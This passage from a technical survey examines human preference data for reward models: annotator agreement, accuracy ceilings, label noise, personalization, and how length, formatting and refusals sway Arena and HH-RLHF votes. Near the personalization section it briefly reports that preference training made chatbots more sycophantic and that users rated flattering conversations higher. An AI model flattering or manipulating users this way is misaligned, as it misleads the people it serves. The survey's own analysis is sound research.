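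| HH-RLHF | researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 63–75.5%, if they are one population | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Safe RLHF, one overall verdict | crowdworkers with each other | 61.65% | 62–74% | *Safe RLHF* |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness only | crowdworkers with each other | 69.00% | 69–81% | *Safe RLHF* |
| Safe RLHF, safety only | crowdworkers with each other | 66.53% | 67–79% | *Safe RLHF* |

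Clearer instructions can have an effect of similar size. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which introduces a test set of questions about images, reports that some annotators in a pilot study flagged ambiguities, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the instructions were improved, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

Measured agreement also depends on whether annotators may declare a tie. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which trained in-house annotators and outside annotators each marked 209 pairs as better, worse or the same. The two groups gave the same mark 70% of the time and opposite marks 4.5% of the time, or on about nine pairs. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. A forced choice would have turned some of those ties into opposite marks and others into agreement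 by luck.

All of these are averages, and the same average can come from different mixes of pairs. Datasets that keep several people's labels for each pair are more informative. The benchmark *HREF* (2024) has four annotations per pair. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also keep individual annotators' labels, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses both to study the pairs on which people disagree.

### Is there a 60–70% ceiling?

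Lambert and colleagues write that Anthropic's and OpenAI's older test sets "are known to have ceilings on accuracy between 60 and 70%" because annotators disagree. They cite *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which reports agreement of about 60 to 70%, based on 63% for HH-RLHF and 72.6% for InstructGPT. Lambert and colleagues treat the agreement rate as the ceiling, but it is only the lowest the ceiling could be. Agreement of 60% allows a ceiling of up to 72%, and agreement of 70% allows one of up to 82%.

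Lambert and colleagues' own results contradict the supposed 70% ceiling. One reward model in their tables scored 76.7% on 9,000 comparisons of OpenAI summaries, and another scored 75.7% on 6,192 Anthropic helpfulness pairs. The standard errors are about half a point, so luck can't explain scores this far above 70%. Meta's score of 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries is also above the ceiling.

The 75.7% score slightly exceeds the 75.5% limit implied by 63% agreement. Even to match that limit, a model would have to pick the more popular response on every pair, and every pair would need the same split. The more likely explanation is that crowdworkers agree with one another more often than they agree with Anthropic's researchers. Test pairs leaking into the model's training data could also produce such a score.

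### Errors in the test labels

Disagreement also lowers measured accuracy in a way that is easy to calculate. Call the response that most people prefer the true winner, and let a be the share of pairs on which a predictor picks it. Suppose a share ε of the test labels point to the other response, whether through carelessness or because a minority voter supplied them. The predictor gets credit when it is right and the label is too, and also when both are wrong:

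measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = a(1 − 2ε) + ε.

With a = 0.90 and ε = 0.25, the measured accuracy is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. So a predictor that picks the true winner 90% of the time appears to be right 70% of the time. A perfect predictor would score 75%, the ceiling, because 1 − ε is the share of labels that match the majority.

Flipped labels also shrink the measured differences between models. With 25% of labels flipped, a ten-point difference in true accuracy appears as five points, and detecting it with the same confidence takes roughly four times as many test pairs.

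Solving the formula for true accuracy gives an answer that depends heavily on ε. A measured accuracy of 65% implies a true accuracy of 75% if ε is 0.2 and 87.5% if ε is 0.3.

The formula also assumes that label errors are equally common on pairs that are easy for the model and pairs that are hard for it. They probably aren't, because close calls are harder for both people and models. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with no label errors and a model that is always right. On the other half, opinion is almost evenly split, so nearly half the labels go against the slight majority, and the model picks the majority's choice 60% of the time. Its true accuracy is 80%, and its measured accuracy is about 75%. The average ε is about 0.25, so using the formula to correct the measured accuracy for label noise would give an estimate of about 100%, well above the true 80%.

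### Errors in the training labels

Errors in the training labels do less damage than errors in the test labels, because random mistakes partly cancel out. If 70% of people prefer A and someone flips 30% of the labels at random, A is still marked as preferred in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. With enough data, a model will still learn to pick A, but with less confidence. The majority response keeps its majority as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped at random.

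In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a growing share of the training pairs. They used four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and four datasets, including HH-RLHF and the Arena votes from the LMSYS contest with ties removed. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. On the Arena votes, every model kept at least 92%.

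These percentages understate the loss, because a model that learned nothing would still score 50%. Suppose a model's best accuracy is 70%, or 20 points above chance. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it scores 66.5% and loses about a sixth of its advantage over chance. If it keeps 79%, it scores about 55% and loses about three quarters of that advantage. The 79% was the worst case, Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, so the model was not really robust there.

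HH-RLHF may have had more noise to begin with, as Shen and colleagues suggest. If a quarter of the original labels go against the majority, flipping 30% of all labels at random raises that share to 40%.

Flipping more labels mainly lowered the models' confidence, moving their predicted probabilities towards 50%. On the UltraFeedback dataset, whose labels come from a language model, the models had been overconfident, so this shift reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086.

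Human errors are less random than these flips. Sun and colleagues therefore simulated annotators who made more mistakes on close pairs, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%, and trained reward models on 40,000 of their labels. They judged each reward model by the quality of the response it picked out of 500 candidates. Performance fell as errors increased, and it fell more for Bradley–Terry models than for classifiers trained to label each response separately as a winner or a loser. Bradley–Terry models outperformed the classifiers only when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong.

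Wang and colleagues looked for errors already present in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average, even after the models had been trained on the label. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response was "That's a tough one," and the rejected response gave several pieces of advice.

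They then sorted the validation pairs by this gap and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap, 54.4% of those with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of those with the most negative gap. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the training data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping those labels improved it. Some improvement was expected because the ten models had picked out the labels that went against the pattern in the rest of the data. The experiment can't separate mistakes from sincere minority preferences, since both would go against that pattern.

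### Measuring the ceiling with several votes

With only a few votes on each pair, an evaluator will overestimate the ceiling by taking the share of votes for the more popular response and averaging it over all pairs. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair, so the true ceiling is 50%. If each pair gets three votes, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the estimated ceiling will average ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 75%.

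The error arises because the same votes both pick the winner and score it. Splitting the annotators into two groups removes this error, with the first group's majority serving as the prediction and the second group's votes as the labels. In the evenly split example, the prediction then matches a label 50% of the time, which is correct.

Holding out one person's vote and predicting it from the majority of the others gives an unbiased estimate of how well a group of that size predicts a new vote. This estimate is below the ceiling because a small group sometimes has the wrong majority. If every pair of responses splits people 75.5 to 24.5, the ceiling is 75.5%, but a majority of three predicts a fourth person's vote 68% of the time, and a majority of eleven predicts a twelfth person's vote 74% of the time. The more obvious method, counting how many votes agree with the majority they helped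 form, overestimates the ceiling and gives about 81.5% with three votes. Reporting both estimates is more informative than choosing one, because the true ceiling lies between them.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applies annotator splitting to a related problem, predicting which emotion people see in a short text. The main dataset has only 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated unavoidable error rate ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, so the estimated accuracy ceiling also varied by 13 points. Estimates of the share of a classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible. The only firm conclusion was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. Inoshita also sensibly recommends treating a classifier that appears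 to beat the ceiling as a sign of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched scoring, rather than superhuman performance.

None of these methods works on Arena votes, because each battle starts from one user's own prompt and receives only that user's vote. That leaves no agreement rate to calculate and no second group of voters to hold out. It is impossible to tell from the votes whether everyone would agree on a set of battles or a quarter of people would have voted the other way.

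The accuracy of the best predictor so far gives a lower limit on the highest accuracy possible. Arena's in-house reward model scored 75.3% in *DualEval*, so even allowing for sampling error, the ceiling on pairs like those is unlikely to be much below 73%. We can't rule out any higher ceiling, even 100%, from the votes alone. Showing old battles to new people would supply more votes, but these people would be judging answers to someone else's question. Their agreement with the original voters would give only another lower limit.

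## Is the disagreement noise, or do people want different things?

Suppose half of a chatbot's users always prefer the shorter of two answers and the other half always prefer the longer one. A reward model gives each response one score for everybody, so whichever answer it scores higher, it matches 50% of the votes. A model that was also given each voter's group could match 100%.

If every user instead picks at random, the votes again split evenly and the reward model still gets 50%, but knowing the voter no longer helps. The training data look the same in both cases. A model that gives each response a single score has to treat a stable difference in taste as random variation.

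*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. If a particular person picks response A with probability p, the best predictor that knows who is voting will be right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Averaged over people, this accuracy is never lower than the best possible accuracy without information about the voter. The two are equal when everyone leans toward the same response, even if some lean more strongly than others.

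Repeated judgments can separate taste from noise. The formula for agreement between two people also works for one person who judges the same pair twice, independently: the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over people, the difference between the two rates is

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × the variance of p.

If everyone picks at random, self-agreement and agreement between people are both 50%, and the variance is zero. With the two fixed groups, self-agreement is 100% and agreement between people is 50%. Real people might fall somewhere between. If they pick their group's favorite 80% of the time, they repeat their choices 68% of the time, and a model that always predicts their group's favorite is right 80% of the time.

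### Why annotators disagree

Few datasets contain repeated judgments, so researchers have mostly looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs of responses. *Diverging Preferences* covers pairs on which annotators chose different responses, except those where every preference was slight or a tie. The pairs it covers made up about 39% of the MultiPref dataset and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and one pair could fall into several.

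| Type of cause | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
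| Refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. For example, one pair of responses addressed whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, so people might understandably differ over which they prefer.

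The taxonomy is weaker evidence than it looks that people want different things. The causes it lists are the researchers' interpretations, and when three of them labeled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Many pairs differ in length, but that doesn't establish that an annotator who chose the short answer would choose it again, or would choose the short answer to another question. When a prompt is ambiguous, annotators may want the same thing from a chatbot and still disagree about what the person who wrote the prompt meant.

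The study also tested reward models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, including pairs on which annotators agreed. Models that give each response a single score matched 64–66% of individual labels on MultiPref and 67–68% on HelpSteer2. A small gap between the two scores in a pair did not predict that people would disagree. Its AUC for picking out divisive pairs was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

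A model that predicts how much people's scores will vary, as well as each response's average score, did better, with an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. But its accuracy was no higher than that of the best ordinary models, because knowing that people will disagree doesn't help predict which response a particular person will prefer.

A model that predicts disagreement can still help an evaluator find prompts where a single verdict is misleading. The researchers used a similar model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. A developer whose policy is to refuse such requests would lose points for a choice that people disagree about.

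### Asking the same person twice

In a small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

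If the two judgments were independent, self-agreement of 68% would put the highest possible accuracy in predicting these people's choices somewhere between 68% and 80%, even for a model fitted perfectly to each person. That range is rough, because the standard error on the 68% is at least 5 points and all the judgments came from ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so the 68% understates how often they would repeat a forced choice. Remembering their earlier answers would instead inflate the figure.

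The 68% is within the 60–80% range typical of agreement between different people, which suggests that much disagreement comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. But the researchers had selected these pairs for large differences between the responses, and nobody else judged them. The variance of p remains unknown without an agreement rate between different people on the same pairs.

People are also inconsistent within a single session. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots side by side, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The top-ranked chatbot also had the highest rating 68.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Participants were more consistent about what they wanted in general than in their judgments of particular chatbots. All had taken part in an earlier study, PRISM, and 92% said the descriptions they had written two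 years before still reflected their preferences.

### How much knowing the person helps

Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a reward model that can adapt to a new user. It first uses many raters' choices to learn numerical features of responses. It then scores a response for a particular user as a weighted sum of those features, using weights specific to that user. A new user's weights can be fitted by ordinary logistic regression from a few examples. When fitted to 10 choices from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 examples in their prompts, did no better than chance.

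All 500 users were computer simulations. The researchers defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and each simulated user either liked or disliked each property. The user always chose the response with the higher total and never got distracted or changed their mind, so a perfect model would score 100%. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find stable tastes from a few choices when such tastes exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are among people. Another test, described as modeling groups of real users, used existing reward models as the users and removed the pairs on which they mostly agreed.

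In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) recorded 44,226 decisions by 8,167 unpaid players of interactive stories, who usually chose what should happen next from four options. These were real choices, though not between chatbot responses. The researchers trained predictors on the first 80% of each player's decisions and tested them on the rest.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.4% |
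| GPT-5 without the player's history | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | 34.2% |
| Most popular option | 36.4% |
| Matrix factorization | 37.7% |

Matrix factorization is a method from recommender systems that infers a player's tastes from patterns in many players' past choices. It beat the popularity rule by only 1.3 points, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5 did worse than the popularity rule even when given the player's history, but that comparison is a little unfair, since the rule used data on other players' choices that GPT-5 didn't have.

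The gain from matrix factorization came from people who had played only one game, where it scored 38.4% and the popularity rule scored 35.2%. Among people who had played several games, the popularity rule did better, 37.8% to 36.8%. If players had strong tastes that carried over between stories, a longer history should have helped. Xu and colleagues suggest that the more active players may have been exploring. They also caution that the 63.6% of choices the popularity rule missed could reflect either stable tastes or the context of each decision.

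To measure the benefit of personalization, Kirk and colleagues trained one chatbot on the pooled choices of PRISM participants and another that also learned a representation of each participant. When the participants returned two years later and chose among four first responses, 31.8% picked the personalized chatbot's and 28.5% picked the pooled one's. Of the people who picked either of these two, 52.7% picked the personalized one. That small lead was borderline statistically significant, and the difference in first-place rankings after longer conversations was not significant.

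*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Its 2,830 questions each come from a different user and have a rubric of what that user wanted from an answer. Without information about the user, strong models typically scored around 70%, and the best, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 72–76% depending on the subject. With the true rubric, Gemini-3-Flash scored 98–99%.

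However, Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair, one to satisfy the rubric and the other to avoid it. The benchmark counts the first as "chosen", though no user chose between them. The 98% therefore measures how often a model with the rubric recognizes the response written to follow it. It doesn't show how often real users would choose that response, or whether they would make the same choice twice. Human annotators checked the pairs, but they scored the responses against the same rubrics.

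The accuracy without the rubric also needs careful interpretation. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", was 61–65% accurate, so part of the signal is in the writing style. The annotators also rated the rejected responses as somewhat less helpful in general. Adding a user's raw history to the prompt generally lowered accuracy, but first converting the history into a predicted rubric recovered the loss and often produced a small gain.

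### For and against personal reward models

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a shared reward model favors the majority over everyone else. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% want caveats, training on their pooled choices produces a direct chatbot. Someone with minority preferences on formality, detail and tone gets a poor fit on all three. Gârbacea accepts that preferences change with mood and context, but argues that some, such as communication style and level of expertise, are fairly stable. Gârbacea therefore sees inconsistency as a reason to model context better rather than give up on personal models.

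That argument is strongest when people express the same preference repeatedly, such as when a programmer always wants code without an explanation. It is weaker when the two responses are about equally good. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, examined 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday prompts. Voters had picked a winner in 78.8% of them. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 50 pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of cases.

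Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each response. The reasons for winning and losing responses were practically indistinguishable. For example, GPT-4o cited detail as a reason in one pair and brevity in another. The researchers conclude that people's preferences conflict. But GPT-4o guessed the reasons without hearing from the voters, and the same pattern would appear if many voters had no strong preference and chose almost arbitrarily.

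The votes were not all arbitrary, since the best ordinary reward model averaged 68.7% on two test sets drawn from them. If a share x of votes were coin flips, no model could expect to score above 1 − x/2, so at most about 63% of these votes were. Jia and colleagues' model scored 97% when given the preference criteria, but GPT-4o had derived those criteria from the same pairs of responses. The 98% in Personalized RewardBench has the same weakness.

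A chatbot that knows more about people can also give them answers they like less. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared an answer that drew on their personal details with one that didn't. They preferred the personal answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%. When the researchers told the chatbot to use personal details wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

Some objections to personalization would hold even if people's tastes were stable. A detailed model of a person's preferences could be used to manipulate them or to avoid ever challenging their views. Kirk and colleagues found that preference training made chatbots more sycophantic, and that among conversations of the same length, people rated the more sycophantic ones higher. Gârbacea proposes personalizing tone, length and technical level while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety for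 everyone.

So far, personalization has produced measured gains of only a few points among real people. This fits the view that much disagreement is noise, but it could also mean that the methods are poor or had too little data on each person. Such data are scarce. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a test set from real users' choices, starting with 13,383 Arena users and keeping 131 after filtering. Barreto and colleagues' theory suggests that, for a fixed number of labels, each should come from a different person. That may be good advice for training a reward model, but measuring stable taste requires several people to judge the same pairs more than once.

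## How much do length, formatting and refusals explain?

Although individual voters disagree, some properties make a response more popular on average, and a few of them are easy to count. Always picking the longer response predicts Arena votes with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the best 2024 reward model, so this rule achieves more than half of that model's advantage over chance. Formatting and refusals further improve prediction on Arena, but features of this kind explain much less on HH-RLHF.

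### Picking the longer response

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer response was the preferred one in three early datasets. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. The figure was 59.6% for technical answers from the website Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. It was 63.1% in RLCD, but nobody chose between those responses. A language model wrote the worse response in each pair after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", so the 63.1% reflects how that model writes rather than what people prefer.

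Reward models trained on the two human datasets scored 61.5% and 70%, so the length rule beat chance by about half as much as they did. Length may not account for half of their advantage, though, because the rule and the models could be right about different pairs. Singhal and colleagues also removed training pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length gap. Reward models trained on the remaining pairs scored 52.6% on WebGPT and 61.9% on Stack Exchange. Some of the drop may come from having less data. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing besides length from WebGPT, but quite a lot from Stack Exchange's technical answers.

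Length matters less in HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra found that the chosen text was on average only about three words longer than the rejected text.

### Style control on Arena

In August 2024, Arena's staff added four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry regression that estimates each chatbot's strength, β. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the formula became

P(A wins) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

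The four z's compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages. Each z is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then rescaled so that the four coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the same difference in length count for much more when the answers are short. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference gives 20/1020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

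The regression estimates the chatbots' strengths (β) and the style coefficients (γ) together, so each β is a chatbot's strength after adjusting for its style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reported new coefficients from a version that also included tone and emojis.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
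| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Rescaling usually makes one unit equal to one standard deviation. If it does here, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of votes (σ(0.238)) when the two chatbots are equally strong. An answer with one standard deviation more headers wins only 50.7%.

These coefficients depend on which other variables are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length.

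Tone matters little once the regression accounts for other factors. Chen and colleagues had a language model classify each chatbot's tone, and no coefficient for tone was larger than 0.043 in either direction. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but much of that raw figure probably reflects the length of cheerful answers and the strength of the chatbots that write them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users type prompts like "Roast me".

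Controlling for style moved some chatbots a long way in the 2024 rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed in first place.

The effects of style also vary with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), they differed for search-equipped chatbots, so Arena returned to a plain Bradley–Terry model for that leaderboard in August 2025. In May 2026, it corrected for two further biases in battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat: voters favored the response on the left and chatbots from the same company as the one they had just been using. A competing platform adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). A reward model given only the text can't use screen position or loading time, so votes decided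 by those factors are noise to the model.

### Finding features without choosing them first

Style control accounts only for features that researchers chose to measure. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that starts without a predefined list of features.

The method first uses an embedding model to convert each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to summarize this difference with 32 features and reconstruct it from them. Only about four features are nonzero for a typical pair. These steps don't use the human choices.

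Next, GPT-5 reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it if the match is statistically significant. Finally, they estimate each feature's effect on the choice with a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the feature's effect with length held constant.

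The descriptions are only approximate, with an average correlation of 0.33 with the features they describe. But they seem to capture some of people's reasons. In one dataset, annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. People may judge responses to those questions by correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to represent. The results therefore apply to open-ended conversation and may overstate the role of form in a dataset that includes all kinds of questions.

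The researchers then predicted choices from the 32 features alone and compared the results with those of a reward model they had fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The average AUC over five datasets was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for the reward model.

This AUC is not the pooled one that makes reward models look worse than they are. Each case is a whole pair, and it counts as positive if the response shown first won. Suppose the predicted gap between the two responses has a mean of μ in positive cases and −μ in negative ones, with a standard deviation of s in both. Two randomly drawn gaps, one of each kind, then differ by 2μ on average, with a standard deviation of √2 × s. So

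AUC = Φ(√2 × μ/s), and pairwise accuracy = Φ(μ/s).

By this conversion, an AUC of 0.672 corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, and 0.766 to about 70%. The conversion seems roughly right. On the Community Alignment dataset, the reward model's AUC was 0.769, which converts to an accuracy of 70%, and the researchers measured 68.6%.

| Dataset | AUC, 32 features | AUC, full embedding | AUC, reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
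|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The 93% for Arena is a share of only what one fairly small reward model could predict. Arena's in-house model, trained on millions of votes, was right on 75% of a different set of pairs, which suggests that more of people's preferences can be predicted.

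Surprisingly, WIMHF found that predictions from embeddings of the prompt and response together were no better on average than predictions from the response alone. It suggests that this is because a response often reveals the prompt. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" makes the request fairly clear.

The prediction method is probably part of the reason. In a logistic regression on differences, anything the prompt adds equally to both responses cancels out. The prompt can help only by changing how much some property of a response matters, and a simple regression can capture little of that. When Movva and colleagues added prompt-response interaction terms, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The reward model, which processes the prompt and response together, reached 0.789. HH-RLHF mixes ordinary requests with attempts to provoke bad behavior, so whether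 a refusal is right or useless depends on the conversation. The simple regression therefore doesn't show that people ignore the question when they choose.

### Form, stance and subject matter

The features fall loosely into three groups: the response's form, its stance towards the request, and its subject matter. The effects below are changes in the predicted win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

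| Kind | Dataset | Feature | Effect | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Form | Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Stance | Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Stance | Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Stance | HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
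| Stance | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Subject matter | Arena | Avoids sexual content | −14 | 9% |
| Subject matter | Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

This table shows why it is hard to divide features into "surface" ones, which people often say reward models learn, and "semantic" ones, which they say the models should learn instead. A refusal is a surface feature in the sense that a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" makes it easy to detect. But it is also semantic, because whether the user gets what they asked for is about as substantial a difference as two responses can have.

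Lists are a matter of form, but they can make an answer more useful. One annotator in the Community Alignment dataset preferred a list of stops on a bicycle tour because it made the route easier to follow. However, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the dataset's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, and annotators differed more on this feature than on any other.

The sustainability result, by contrast, looks like a preference about content, but annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. For variety, the dataset includes chatbot responses written to reflect different values. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended thrift shopping. A general dislike of environmentalism would be odd among these annotators, because 75% of them place themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained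 on these pairs could learn to score responses lower for mentioning sustainability, even when it is relevant.

The same feature can also help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Arena voters vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer a refusal when the request is violent or illegal. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF.

On Arena, the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one chatbot declined a sexual or harmful request and the other complied. Voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes where this feature was strongest and recalculated the ratings. Of 30 chatbots, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. Arena's style terms would not have corrected for this effect, because they cover length and formatting but not refusals.

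### Four features and an eleven-point gain

Oprea and Bâra report that simple features matter much more in HH-RLHF. They gave ten language models four extra inputs for each response: its length, a toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Accuracy rose for all ten models. The best, a reward model with about 435 million parameters, went from 72% to 83%.

| Inputs | Pairwise accuracy |
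|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

This is surprising because all four features are computed from text that the model already receives. They could still help because the toxicity and similarity scores come from other neural networks, which had their own training data and may have learned things that a small reward model didn't. Long conversations may also have exceeded the model's input limit, in which case the features would carry information about the missing part.

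Other details make the gain hard to accept. The features barely differ between chosen and rejected responses. The refusal detector flagged 72–73% of both, which is far too many for a dataset of mostly cooperative chat. The detector may be inaccurate, or it may have flagged text in earlier turns that both responses share, since the "chosen" and "rejected" columns in the example data contain whole conversations.

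Oprea and Bâra argue that features with weak individual effects can be informative in combination, but their results provide little evidence of this. The four separate gains are 3, 6, 2 and 5 points, which add up to 16, while the combined gain is 11, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce one another. The gains were also largest for the models that were already best, whereas one would expect weaker models to benefit most. The effect is still possible in principle, because whether a refusal is good depends on whether the request is harmful. Refusals could therefore be equally common among preferred and rejected responses and still be informative when combined with the request.

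The result also conflicts with other work on the same dataset. WIMHF's 32 features reached an AUC of only 0.587 on HH-RLHF, though with the prompts left out and objective questions removed. The 83% figure is also well above the rough ceiling of 75.5% for HH-RLHF. It would be possible only if crowdworkers agreed with one another on at least 72% of pairs.

Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The public test set has 8,550 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 0.4 points, but the paper doesn't report how many pairs the final evaluation used. It describes "filtering inconsistent samples" but doesn't report how many pairs this removed, and the only inconsistent pairs it identifies are those with identical responses. It also describes splitting the data into training and test sets, although HH-RLHF already comes with a split. A new random split could put different turns of the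 same conversation in both sets.

Filtering and splitting would probably raise the accuracy both with and without the extra features, so they don't explain the gap between the two, but a mistake in computing the features could. The most useful check would be to train a model on the four features alone, without the text. If it scored close to 50%, the features could help only through their interaction with the text, and if it scored far above that, the near-identical averages would need explaining. Without that test or a replication, the 72% is the safer figure, and it agrees with other results on HH-RLHF.

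### Do people like length itself?

Suppose voters care only about how many useful facts a response contains, and the longer response has more of them in 60% of pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response would then be right 60% of the time, even though adding filler to an answer would win no votes.

If people prefer longer answers because they are more informative, style control would attribute part of an informative chatbot's success to length and rank the chatbot too low. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example that explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Chen and colleagues make the same point about tone.

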